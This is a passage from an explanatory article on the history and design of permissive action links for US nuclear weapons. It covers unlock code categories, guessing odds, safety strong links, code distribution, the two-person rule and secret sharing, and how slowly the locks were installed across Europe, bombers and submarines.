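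Category A went on missiles, and crews entered the code with a portable device that plugged into the weapon. Category B was for bombs, and its main advantage was that a pilot could enter the code from the cockpit. An alert aircraft could take off with its bomb still locked, and the pilot might receive the code only in the air. This partly answered Holifield's complaint about allied aircraft, since a foreign pilot who took off without the code could not arm his bomb.

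With category D, a weapon could accept several codes. One version took six six-digit unlock codes, any of which would allow arming. If weapons share some codes and not others, headquarters can unlock a chosen group with one number and leave the rest locked. Anderson connects this to the shift in strategy from massive retaliation to measured response. A president planning massive retaliation needed only to unlock everything or nothing, but under measured response he might want to release, say, all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else. Some codes had other purposes, such as training codes, which made the lock respond as it would in an exercise while the weapon stayed locked.

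Crews could also change the code on the later locks. Custodians who received the combinations in an emergency, as Wiesner's plan allowed, would still know them afterward, and the president could regain the earlier degree of control only if someone put new codes into the weapons. Anderson gives recovery from false alarms as the reason for making codes changeable in the field. He adds that maintenance on an exposed lock might reveal its code, so it was unacceptable to put the same number in every weapon.

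### Code length and the number of tries

Suppose that someone chose an n-digit code at random, and that a person who knows nothing about it may make k different guesses before the lock stops accepting them. There are 10^n possible codes, so the chance of success is

k / 10^n.

The chance of guessing the code within ten tries is 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code, 1 in 100,000 for six digits and 1 in 100 billion for twelve. Ten is an illustrative number, since the real limits are not public.

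The limit on tries matters as much as the length of the code because both enter the same fraction. Adding a digit divides the guesser's chance by ten, and so does cutting the permitted tries from ten to one. A twelve-digit lock that allowed a million tries would be as easy to guess as a six-digit lock that allowed one, since the chance in both cases is one in a million. With no limit, k can rise to 10^n, where success is certain and the length of the code affects only how long it takes. Category A had four digits and no listed limit, so the later version of B improved on it considerably by limiting tries, without adding a digit.

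Longer codes are harder to enter correctly under terrible conditions. Anderson reports that the weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable on the battlefield, which may be why no PAL category uses a longer code. A strict limit on tries can also lock out authorized users. If a frightened custodian gets each digit wrong one time in a hundred, he will make at least one mistake in about 6 percent of six-digit entries and about 11 percent of twelve-digit entries. With a twelve-digit code and only one try, roughly one authorized weapon in nine would fail because of a typing error. If he had ten tries and his mistakes were independent, the chance of his failing every time would be less than one in a billion. Allowing ten tries instead of one makes the code easier to guess, but only by as much as removing one digit would.

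Choosing how many tries to allow is a small case of the always/never dilemma, and here, unusually, the compromise sacrifices little. But extra tries help only when the custodian enters the code incorrectly. If headquarters sent the wrong number, or the message arrived garbled, he could enter it exactly as received ten times and still lock himself out.

Sources differ on what happens after someone enters too many wrong codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists a lockout, which in the later category B lasts until someone resets it. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin says in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that the weapon is permanently disabled. They may both be right about different models. A permanent lockout protects better if the weapon is in hostile hands, but a confused crew could also disable its own weapon.

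Giving a lock several valid codes allows weapons to be unlocked in groups, but it also makes each lock somewhat easier to open by guessing. If a category D lock has six valid codes at once, ten random guesses have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success. Splitting a code between two people makes a longer code more valuable. Someone who legitimately holds half of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left, so ten tries would give him a 1 in 100 chance. With half of a twelve-digit code, his chance would be 1 in 100,000, the same as an outsider's against a six-digit code.

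All of these figures assume a randomly chosen code, an assumption at issue in the dispute over whether Minuteman crews used eight zeros. They also measure only the chance of guessing the code, so one in 100 billion should not be read as the chance that someone misuses the weapon. Stevens writes that the risk of deliberate unauthorized use depends on the threat and cannot meaningfully be expressed as a probability, so analysts work through scenarios instead.

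### Locks and safety devices

A nuclear weapon also contains safety devices that stop it from detonating by accident in a crash, a fire or a lightning strike. People often confuse these with PALs, which guard against unauthorized use, because both block the path to detonation until they receive a particular signal.

The main safety system surrounds the parts that set off the explosives with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Energy can get through only at a strong link, a rugged switch that stays open until it receives a special signal. The Nuclear Weapon Archive compares the strong link to a drawbridge over a moat. Inside the barrier are weak links, parts designed to fail under less heat or shock than it would take to break the barrier or the strong link. An accident that breaks either one should therefore already have disabled the weapon.

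Sandia Lab News (2013) describes how this works on a missile. An accelerometer closes its circuits only if the missile's boost phase goes as it should, and then the missile sends a signal that powers up the system. Two strong links guard against power being supplied by accident. Each needs its own signal to open a shutter inside the weapon, one electrical and the other magnetic.

The special signal is called a unique signal, and it works differently from a PAL code. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with a series of two-way choices. The signal arrives as a sequence of events, each of type A or type B. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, but a wrong one locks it in the safe position. In a typical strong link, the correct sequence is built into steel teeth.

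Bellovin gives the length as 24 bits, which allows 2^24, or about 16.8 million, different sequences. A source of completely random events would therefore have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of producing the right one on a single attempt. But Mueller and colleagues emphasize that accidents aren't completely random. The layout of a circuit board or the arrangement of wires in a cable can make some signals more likely than others when things go wrong, and nobody can predict all these tendencies. The engineers therefore choose a pattern that mixes the two types of event irregularly throughout. A damaged wire that kept producing the same pulse would fail at the first change, so a source that tends to repeat itself should be even less likely to succeed than a random one.

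Mueller and colleagues write that the unique signal's pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. Publishing it does no harm because it protects against accidents such as fires, not deliberate misuse. A PAL code has to stay secret because the PAL works only if unauthorized people don't know the code. A strong link can lock after one mistake, while a PAL usually allows several. This is partly because equipment normally sends the unique signal (Bellovin notes that a keyboard is not a suitable way to enter it), whereas people have to enter a PAL code and will sometimes get it wrong.

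Safety engineers can also set numerical goals that lock designers cannot. Stevens gives the threshold for an accidental nuclear detonation as one in a million per exposure to a severe accident. If each of two strong links fails in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one in a million. This calculation depends on independence, which is easy to assume without justification. Anderson describes how the Air Force mistakenly flew six missiles with live warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Several people were supposed to check the missiles along the way, but each skipped or skimmed the check. Five people who each miss an error one time in ten would together miss it one time in 100,000, but only if none of them relaxes because others are also checking. Two well-designed switches are better in this respect, because the presence of one does not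 make the other less reliable.

An American rule that Anderson calls "authorization, environment, intent" sets three conditions for using a nuclear weapon. The president must have authorized its use, and the PAL code represents that authorization. The weapon must have sensed conditions characteristic of its delivery, such as weightlessness for a missile warhead or an acceleration of thousands of g for an artillery shell. And the officer in charge must unambiguously command its use. Atomic demolition charges were an exception because soldiers carried them to the target and set them off with a timer. Nothing distinctive happened to them on the way, so a special container had to replace the environmental check.

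Locks and safety devices have different purposes, so they should operate at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A lock should open as soon as practical after a valid authorization arrives, so that the forces are ready to act. Sandia used separate hardware in the weapon and separate teams of engineers for the two.

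This difference mattered for the B61-5, a bomb the Air Force put on alert under F-4 aircraft in NATO. The aging F-4 had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be about as late as practicable. The Air Force instead disabled the strong link when it loaded the bomb, and kept its bombs that way on peacetime alert. They still had their coded locks but lacked one of their two protections against accidental detonation. Stevens was right to object, because a coded lock does not make a bomb safer in a fire.

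### Bellovin's design lesson

Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, tried to work out the design of PALs from published sources and papers he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He wanted to know whether PALs held lessons for ordinary computer security. His advice on controlling access was to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." A lock should interrupt something the weapon needs in order to work, however someone tries to use it. A lock on the control panel would be inadequate if the weapon could also take commands from elsewhere.

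He drew a second principle from his reading, that the lock should contain nothing that reveals the code. Someone who took the lock apart and understood every component should still not learn how to arm the weapon. The code belongs with the people entitled to release it.

The evidence for the first principle is good, at least in outline. Stevens confirms that the locks are open switches in the arming circuits, and Agnew's 1961 proposal put the switch in the same place. Bellovin also had published sources for the features visible from outside: the six- and twelve-digit codes, the shutdown after too many wrong codes, and the separate codes for arming, testing and changing the key.

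Bellovin's account of how a PAL works inside the weapon is mostly inference. He read several sources as hinting that a PAL controls one of the strong links. This would be an elegant design, but it is hard to reconcile with the account of Stevens, who worked on these weapons and says that safety and use control did not share hardware functions. Bellovin also suggested that the first PALs used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, because engineers in 1962 understood rotors well and trusted them. He labeled this a hypothesis, and it is still unconfirmed. He stated as fact that the newest model uses a microprocessor, but he was guessing about what the microprocessor does.

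The principle that the secret should be kept outside the weapon is also an inference, and a less secure one. Bellovin took it from the literature on strong links, where the correct pattern is cut into the device's steel teeth and is not secret. A lock must contain something that distinguishes a right number from a wrong one, so leaving the number out of the manual is not enough to keep the secret outside. Bellovin considered encryption as one possibility. The weapon would store some of its operating instructions in scrambled form, and the code would be the key that unscrambles them. The weapon would then need the code to work, but no component would have to compare it with a stored copy. He found no proof that any PAL works this way, and at the end of his research he admitted that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

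In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2004) distinguished a PAL, which is part of the nuclear weapon itself, from a use control system, which governs the vehicle that launches it. He classed the Minuteman launch code as use control. Such a code can stop a crew from launching the missile, but it does not lock the warhead.

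## Who holds the codes and how they reach the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) checks only the code, so a president controls a locked weapon only while no one else has that code. In the memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner left open who would hold the code, with possibilities ranging from a high headquarters to the custodian beside the weapon.

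The locks work the same way whether a civilian or a military officer holds the codes. If Norstad's headquarters had kept them, a squadron commander would have needed Norstad's approval to use the weapons, but Norstad could still have acted without the president.

Wiesner called getting the code to the weapon "a communication and management problem," which could be very simple or very complex depending on who held the code. If only a high headquarters has the code, fewer people can misuse it, but more telephone lines, radio links and command posts have to survive for it to arrive in time. In 1987 Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official for atomic energy, described the same tradeoff between weakening control by keeping codes in too many places and risking their loss in an attack by keeping them in too few.

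### From the president to the crew

Popular accounts give the president a set of "nuclear codes" that fire the weapons. As far as public sources show, nothing he carries can unlock one. An order depends on several separate things:

| Item | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identification card (the "biscuit") | The president | Showing the Pentagon that the caller is the president |
| Emergency satchel (the "football") | A military aide near the president | Choosing among prepared war plans |
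| Authenticator | The sender and the crew, who have matching copies | Showing the crew that an order is genuine |
| Unlock code | Command centers, until they release it | Making a weapon or missile able to accept an arming or launch command |

The satchel reportedly contains a book of war plans, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president can pick a plan or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, to prepare another. Bill Gulley, a former head of the White House Military Office, wrote in 1980 that the satchel also held a list of sites where the president could shelter, instructions for emergency broadcasts and a card with authentication codes.

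The president now reportedly carries the card himself. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how he would use it. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from the card. The officer takes a correct response as proof that the caller is the president or his surviving successor, although it shows only that the caller has the card.

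Bellovin notes that Jimmy Carter's authentication card once went to the cleaners, and that the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after the 1981 attempt on his life. Neither card could have armed a bomb. Anyone who found one would still have had to reach the command center and impersonate the president. The greater danger was probably that the real president could not have proved his identity without the card.

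Once the duty officer is satisfied, the command center sends the order to the crews. The crews have not spoken to the president, so they need a way to recognize a forged order. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that an authentication came with the order at every step down the chain, "actually almost to the weapon itself." A missile crew opens a safe and compares the code inside with the one it received.

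Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example of how such a code can work and how it can fail. A commander wants to be able to send one of two orders, "Attack Russia" or "Attack China," as a number from 000 to 999. He and his subordinate secretly agree that even numbers mean Russia, odd numbers mean China, and a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The only genuine numbers are therefore 12, 349 and 686.

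An enemy who knows the system but not the secret has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order, however powerful his computer. But if he intercepts the number 12, he can add 337 and send 349 instead. The remainder is unchanged, so the subordinate accepts the order and attacks the wrong country. This always works, so a sound authenticator has to depend on the content of the order as well as on a shared secret.

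An authenticator shows a crew that an order is genuine, but it does not unlock the weapon. To fire a locked weapon, a crew physically needs the unlock code but not a genuine order. Blair and colleagues write that technicians open the PALs on land-based and submarine missile warheads before mounting them. The unlock code that later arrives with the president's order presumably acts on the launch system, which makes it what Bellovin calls use control.

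### Who makes and keeps the codes

The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and eavesdropping agency, generates and distributes all nuclear unlock and launch codes, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. At a hardened and largely underground site near Finksberg, Maryland, its staff oversee an automated process that produces and packages physical keys. The agency's own descriptions are less specific but consistent with this. NSA (2024) reports that it produces and distributes the keys and codes the government uses to secure weapons, and the agency lists cryptographic products for nuclear command and control among its missions. The NSA also makes new codes every day for the president's card and supplies them to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

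The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a general or an admiral usually runs it. In 1946 Congress gave the bombs to a civilian commission outside the armed forces, but no such body is publicly known to hold the codes. Civilian control of the codes depends on the president and the secretary of defense being civilians. Gilpatric made the same argument about the weapons in 1961.

Bellovin concluded that PAL codes are fairly widely distributed in encrypted form, including at Air Force bases. The devices that store unlock codes need nearly as much protection as the weapons. Anderson describes tests on a control device, made for airborne command posts, that was designed to blow itself up before an enemy could read its secrets. Chip fragments a millimeter across survived the explosion, so programmers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the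 chip.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present and agree before anyone handles or launches a nuclear weapon. Air Force instructions require each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. Anderson writes that dual control applies at every level below the president, and that nobody may approach a nuclear weapon alone. Similar rules cover the codes. A container for cryptographic material has two combination locks, and no one person may know both combinations.

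The two-person rule is strictest in a launch control center, the underground post from which a two-officer crew controls a group of Minuteman missiles. The crew keeps its authenticators in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also has a launch key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally takes four people, because a crew in another center must also check the order and turn its keys.

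These precautions make it hard for one disturbed officer to launch a missile. They do much less against officers who agree with one another, because two people who both believe that war has begun can turn both keys.

Cryptographers can apply the two-person rule to the code itself. If two officers each hold half of the digits, each has only the other half to guess. Anderson describes a better method, in which the officers hold two numbers that add up to the code. If the code is 482915, a computer might pick the random number 731604 for one officer and give the other 751311. The officers add their numbers to get 1,482,915 and drop the leading 1 to recover the code. Neither officer can learn anything about the code from one number alone, because every six-digit code is still possible.

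But if either officer dies, the code is lost. In the late 1970s, officials became seriously worried that a Soviet strike on the national leadership would leave the arsenal intact but useless. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented a more flexible method called secret sharing. Anderson illustrates it with an imaginary British rule under which any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon after the prime minister is assassinated.

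The designer represents the code as a point on a vertical axis, draws a random line through it, and gives each minister a different point on the line. One minister's point doesn't reveal the code, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but two ministers' points fix the line and show where it crosses. The designer then lays a random plane through the line and gives each general a point on the plane. Three points fix the plane, so the code can be found by three generals, or by two generals and one minister, whose point also lies on the plane.

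A government can use the mathematics to enforce almost any rule, but it has to choose the rule. Anderson's rule lets three generals arm the weapon without a civilian. A government could instead require at least one minister every time, but then an enemy could prevent anyone from arming the weapon by killing all the ministers.

### How many weapons one code opens

Wiesner also mentioned using different combinations for different weapons, which would give tighter control but make the codes harder to manage. One code for a whole theater is the easiest to send, but anyone who obtained it could unlock every weapon there. If each weapon had its own code, a leaked code would unlock only one. Anderson puts the number of American weapons dispersed to NATO commands at 7,000. Separate six-digit codes for all of them would total 42,000 digits, which would take nearly twelve hours to read over one telephone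 line at a digit a second.

Codes shared by small batches of weapons are a compromise. According to Anderson, the plan after NSAM 160 was for a "universal unlock" message that only the president or his legal successors could give. The difficulty was turning that message securely into a large number of batch codes. Bellovin suggested one possible method, in which the bases already have the PAL codes in encrypted form and the authorization message contains the key to decrypt them. Headquarters would then send one key instead of a long list of codes, and how selectively the president could release weapons would depend on how the keys were divided.

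A technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery should not learn the universal code. Engineers can ensure this with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forward but infeasible to reverse. They can combine the universal code with a weapon's serial number and put the result through the function to get that weapon's own code. Headquarters can then calculate the code for any weapon, but the technician cannot work backward from the one he has seen to the universal code. The universal code must be long, because if it had only six digits, he could run all million possibilities through the function on an ordinary computer and see which one matched.

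### After a limited strike

How the codes are divided matters most when a president wants to use only a few weapons. Blair and colleagues describe a selective unlock code that lets missile crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets. The crews have the keys for their other missiles but lack the codes to arm, target and fire them. If the president released only the selective code, the rest of the force would stay locked.

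But the president has reasons to release more codes than the first strike needs. A missile might fail to fire, or its warhead might malfunction. An important target might appear during the two to seven minutes a land-based crew needs to launch, or the 15 to 20 minutes a submarine crew needs. The president might be about to leave the White House by helicopter and fear losing contact. The command center could therefore send the codes for backup strikes with the first order, along with instructions on when to use them. A submarine crew that has fired one missile can pause and resume later without repeating the full checklist.

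Blair and colleagues argue that the same worries would tempt a president to release the universal unlock code, which would let every land-based and submarine crew launch all its missiles. If he ordered a strike with two missiles from a squadron of 50 but released a code that unlocked the whole squadron, the crews could launch all 50. Ten officers control such a squadron, in crews of two, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command could also transmit orders for further strikes that the president had never approved.

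Locking the missiles again is slow. The NSA must issue new codes, and someone must carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. Cotter wrote that the code system let the government take back control as a crisis subsided. That may be true, but a president trying to keep a nuclear war limited would want the missiles locked within minutes, at the height of the crisis.

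This is a strong argument that control is weakest just after a first strike. It doesn't depend on the universal code, because any code the president releases as a precaution lets crews do more than they have been ordered to do. Whether he would release the universal code is more speculative. Blair and colleagues give plausible motives but no evidence from a war plan or an exercise. Disciplined crews would also still wait for a genuine order.

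They conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes, since no system can offer both wartime flexibility and complete protection against unauthorized launch. They do not consider codes that expire after an hour or codes that headquarters could change by radio. Either might shorten the dangerous period, but an expiring code could also disable a weapon that the president still wanted to use after his communications had failed.

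### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

Some cryptographers have traced the invention of public-key cryptography to the problem of controlling these codes. In conventional cryptography, the sender and receiver share a secret key, while in public-key cryptography each person has a private key to keep and a linked public key to give out. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the owner of the private key can read. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Since nobody else could have produced the signature, the signer can't plausibly deny it later, a property called non-repudiation.

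Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle developed public-key cryptography publicly in the 1970s. James Ellis, a British government cryptographer, had secretly arrived at the idea by 1970. The claim that Americans invented it earlier comes from a 1993 gathering that Diffie organized for the retirement of Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia. Simmons said he had learned of it from Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. About five minutes later, Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer at the NSA, said that NSAM 160 had been the basis for the agency's invention of it in the 1960s, and Simmons nodded vigorously.

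Frazer was in a position to know, but Simmons's agreement adds little. If Simmons really learned of the technique from a magazine, he had no firsthand knowledge of what the NSA had done a decade before. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also claimed that the agency had been first by about ten years, but offered no evidence.

Bellovin looked for evidence that the locks had led to the invention of public-key cryptography. A colleague, Matt Blaze, asked the Kennedy Library for the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and the library got it and Wiesner's memorandum partly declassified. The released text did not mention public keys. But in the scan Bellovin used, long deletions surround Wiesner's statement that the locks "would certainly deter unauthorized use." Bellovin wondered whether "deter" meant that investigators could establish afterward who had ordered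 a weapon's use. *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) reports a lecture in which he still suspected that the need to identify who gave the order was the "crucial seed" of the invention.

A single word is weak evidence for that conclusion. Wiesner's phrase "this equipment" referred to the preset-number locks and mechanical combination locks available in May 1962, and a combination lock does not identify the person who opens it. A lock can also deter misuse in a simpler way, because a soldier who lacks the number knows he will probably fail.

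The locks probably do not use public-key cryptography, because the codes are too short. A twelve-digit code carries about 40 bits of information, while a common modern type of digital signature has 512. Public keys are not kept secret, so if the code were a signature, a thief could copy the key from the lock and test guesses on his own computer, with no limit on wrong tries. At a billion guesses a second, he would get through every twelve-digit number in about 17 minutes. Bellovin found that engineers had built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government did not deploy it.

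Messages higher up the chain of command can be longer, and Bellovin thought presidential authorizations might carry digital signatures. Even at that level, some channels are too slow for signatures. The radio system for reaching submerged submarines sent about one bit a minute, so a 512-bit signature would have taken about eight and a half hours.

Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography to stop a technician from working out the universal code. He gives no source, but this is compatible with Bellovin's conclusion, which was about the lock itself. Frazer's claim is also most plausible if it is about distributing the codes. To carry out Kennedy's order, the government had to put secret numbers into thousands of weapons and get those numbers to the right people, and Bellovin notes that sending unencrypted keys went strongly against NSA practice. Cryptographers working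 on that problem could well have arrived at public-key cryptography, but no document released so far shows that they did.

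## Which weapons were locked late or never

Kennedy's 1962 order covered every nuclear weapon that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands. Wiesner expected technicians to finish installing permissive action links (PALs) by August 1964, but by one account the work took until 1976. Even then, many of the weapons had only the mechanical combination lock that Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap. The Navy's missile submarines had no coded control at sea until the 1990s.

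### Europe from 1962 to 1981

Lemnitzer's briefing papers suggest that installation was to start in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. A joint history by the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov and the American general William Smith reports that some weapons had locks by then. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, although Kennedy had given them top priority. Americans held the warheads, but the missiles were under Turkish control. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. Locks would have made it possible to withhold the code instead. The United States withdrew the Jupiters the following year.

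By the summer of 1964 the program was well behind Wiesner's date. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), dated 22 July, enclosed a modified installation plan that listed, for each weapon system, the type of device, the agency developing it and the requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966. However, censors have removed parts of the schedules, so the state of each system is unclear, and some of the later work was probably for new weapons such as the Pershing missile, which reached Germany that year.

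In December 1964, *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee* (Howard, 1964) described the program's progress to a panel on nuclear proliferation. Howard's safety standards called for "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper orders. Guards, keys or a second officer could count as positive measures, so the armed services could argue that some weapons did not need a coded lock.

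The US Department of State list of control devices, which dates from 1977 or later, shows how far the program had come:

| Lock | Weapons |
|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, older artillery shells, atomic demolition charges |
| Category A | Pershing missile |
| Category B | B28, B43, B53 and early B61 bombs, Walleye glide bomb |
| Category D | Lance missile, later B61 bombs, newer artillery shells |

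At least fifteen years after the order, the 8-inch shell, the Honest John and the Nike Hercules still had the stopgap. Battlefield and air-defense weapons like these made up most of the warheads that Gilpatric planned to send to allied forces in 1962.

The Davy Crockett is missing from the list because the Army had retired it by 1971. According to the White House papers, its small size and forward position made it hard to lock. They also made a lock more desirable, since a soldier could carry off such a small warhead and the enemy might overrun the crew. Its size probably did not make a lock impossible, because the list includes a closely related warhead in a demolition charge with a combination lock.

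In his 2004 lecture slides, Bellovin wrote that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974. The story comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who worked on command and control at the Pentagon in the mid-1970s and later became secretary of the Air Force. According to Reed, an armed quarrel broke out between two NATO members, and the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons. Reed did not name the countries. Greece and Turkey are a reasonable guess, since they nearly went to war over Cyprus in the summer of 1974, but the guess was soon repeated as fact, as in Pickens's *How PALS Help Secure Nuclear Weapons*, a 2007 post on the technology site Slashdot.

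Bellovin's slides also mention a separate, apparent standoff over American weapons between the army and air force of one of the two countries. Reed was well placed to know that weapons lacked locks in 1974, but he was writing thirty years later, and his details of the confrontation are much less certain. He also reported that installation took another two years.

The slides also state that half of all PALs in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks, which is slightly wrong. The figure comes from *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, which states that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had mechanical locks. The figure is compatible with Reed's completion date only if he counted combination locks as PALs.

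The type of lock mattered if someone seized a weapon. Bellovin found that someone could have bypassed the early PALs, though with difficulty, and that some carried false markings to confuse anyone without the manual. By 1964 scientists at Livermore had shown that they could build a weapon that would disable itself if someone tampered with the lock. According to Stein and Feaver, weapons with category D and F locks had this protection. Wiesner's hardest aim, making a stolen weapon useless, had therefore still not been met for at least half of the weapons in Europe in 1981.

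### Bombers and ships

Kennedy's order did not apply to Strategic Air Command's bombers in the United States. Thomas Power, who headed the command until 1964, could have launched the force himself under certain conditions. Bellovin quotes a general who served under him: "I used to worry that General Power was not stable."

In a private communication in 2004, Blair dated the coded controls on bombers and land-based missiles to 1976 or 1977 and attributed them to growing concern about insiders. The date is plausible but weakly documented. If he was right, the Minuteman went without coded controls for more than a decade after the Department of Defense postponed a decision on them in 1963. The B53, a very large bomb that only heavy bombers carried, had a category B lock by the late 1970s.

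Designers of the later B-1 bomber left out the equipment for entering PAL codes from the cockpit, apparently to save money. Crews on alert unlocked the PALs before takeoff. Once a B-1 was in the air, the only coded restraint was a separate switch in the aircraft, which kept the crew from releasing the bombs until they received an authorization code.

The Navy held out longest. Kennedy had chosen a program that included the bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but studies from 1987 and 1993 describe naval weapons at sea as having no active PALs. The Navy used the locks only ashore, and only on certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges. (The PALs that Blair and colleagues describe on submarine missile warheads are already open at sea.)

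The Navy had good reasons for treating ships differently. An enemy or a mutinous ally is much less likely to capture a submarine than a storage site in Germany, and a submarine has no foreign troops in its crew. Submerged submarines are also hard to send messages to. If an attack destroyed the transmitters, a locked submarine might survive with missiles it could not use. Wiesner's reply about the "go code" applies here too. But a submarine might receive an order and miss part of the unlock code, so a lock adds at least one way to fail.

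Jerry Miller, the retired admiral who had testified about authentication in 1976, made the Navy's case in The Submarine Review in about 1987, a year after researchers at Harvard held a conference on putting PALs on Trident submarines. His argument was mostly about trust and partly about the Navy's share of the budget. He thought some of the critics were sensible people with a real fear of nuclear war, but complained that they gave little weight to the "special trust and confidence" that the country places in its officers. He also warned that a less reliable Trident would deter less and weaken the Navy's future role. He had no estimate of how much a lock would reduce reliability, and suggested that some young lieutenants work it out.

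The crews followed demanding procedures instead. The Naval Submarine League, which supports the submarine force, answered critics with a 1984 memo from the chief of naval operations. The memo said that no captain could fire without authorization from the president or a successor, and that several officers besides the captain separately verified the order. A launch also required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the work of most of the crew.

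This stricter form of the two-person rule would have made a secret launch by the captain almost impossible. It would have been less effective against a forged order or officers acting together, because everything needed for a launch was already on board.

In 1992 the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission recommended changing this. It wanted a device on submarine missiles so that it "takes a message from an outside source to employ" them. The Navy had the new system fully working by 1 October 1997, thirty-five years after Kennedy's order and about thirty-seven after the first Polaris submarine went on patrol. If Miller was right that a lock would seriously weaken deterrence, the Navy evidently came to accept that risk.

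### Britain, the Soviet Union and others

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) lists four countries known to have codes that unlock missiles or warheads: the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan. Britain is not on the list. The evidence varies greatly from country to country.

Britain is the clearest example of a nuclear power that relied on its officers. According to a 2007 BBC report that Pickens summarized, British bombs needed no code or second key until 1998. Someone armed a bomb by turning a key like the one for a bicycle lock 90 degrees in a switch. This arrangement probably ended because Britain retired its last aircraft bombs in 1998, not because it added locks.

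*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes a British system that now serves only submarine missiles. The system uses several communication paths and its own encryption so that the prime minister can order a launch at any time. Like an authenticator, this encryption does not prevent a crew from firing without an order. Gower, a retired rear admiral, stresses constant availability, the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

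The United States offered lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. Bellovin says the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people." The armed forces, the KGB and the political officers all had a part in controlling the weapons. This would make a conspiracy hard to organize, since the KGB and the army had little reason to trust each other. The account of the refusal comes from Reed's memoir, so it is an American's version of a Soviet decision, and it does not show that the Soviet Union never used locks. Gribkov implied that it had technical controls at some point, and Russia is on Lewis and Tertrais's list.

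Pakistani officials have said their weapons have coded locks, but little else is public, and no outside inspection has confirmed how the locks work, who has the codes or whether every weapon has one. A government that wants to calm foreign fears about its arsenal has a reason to claim good locks whether or not it has them, but it also has a reason to install them, so the claim may well be true.

France saw early why a government might want a lock on its nuclear weapons. When generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in April 1961, a nuclear device was in the Algerian desert awaiting a test. The government reportedly ordered the test to go ahead to keep the device from the rebels. Detonating a weapon keeps it out of the wrong hands, but it is not a practical way to secure a whole arsenal.

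### How the locks made room for more weapons

Many American commanders disliked PALs, and officials chose the word "Permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive than the original name. The P first stood for "Prohibited," according to Bellovin, or "Prescribed," according to Schlosser.

Bellovin writes that the generals came to accept locks when they realized that locks would let them station tactical weapons nearer the front. A commander has to keep nuclear shells without locks far enough back that the enemy cannot capture and use them. He can keep locked shells with the guns, so the locks increase readiness, which he had expected them to reduce. This explanation makes sense, although Bellovin does not name a general who changed his mind for this reason.

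There is better evidence that the locks affected the president's decisions. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy and Bundy kept the halt on allied shipments in place until PALs were being planned. NSAM 143, the order that ended the halt, also directed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop and produce the links as soon as practicable. The number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe grew by 60 percent between 1961 and December 1963. A January 1964 plan would have nearly tripled the number authorized for allied forces and slightly reduced the number for American forces on foreign soil.

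The locks were only one reason Kennedy resumed shipments to the allies. Washington had already promised them many of these weapons, and Gilpatric argued in March 1962 that withholding them would badly damage the alliance. In December 1962, after he had ordered locks, Kennedy rejected a plan to send out more weapons for American forces and kept to the earlier limits. Still, he had made locks a condition for resuming the allied shipments, so the prospect of locks probably made him more willing to resume them.

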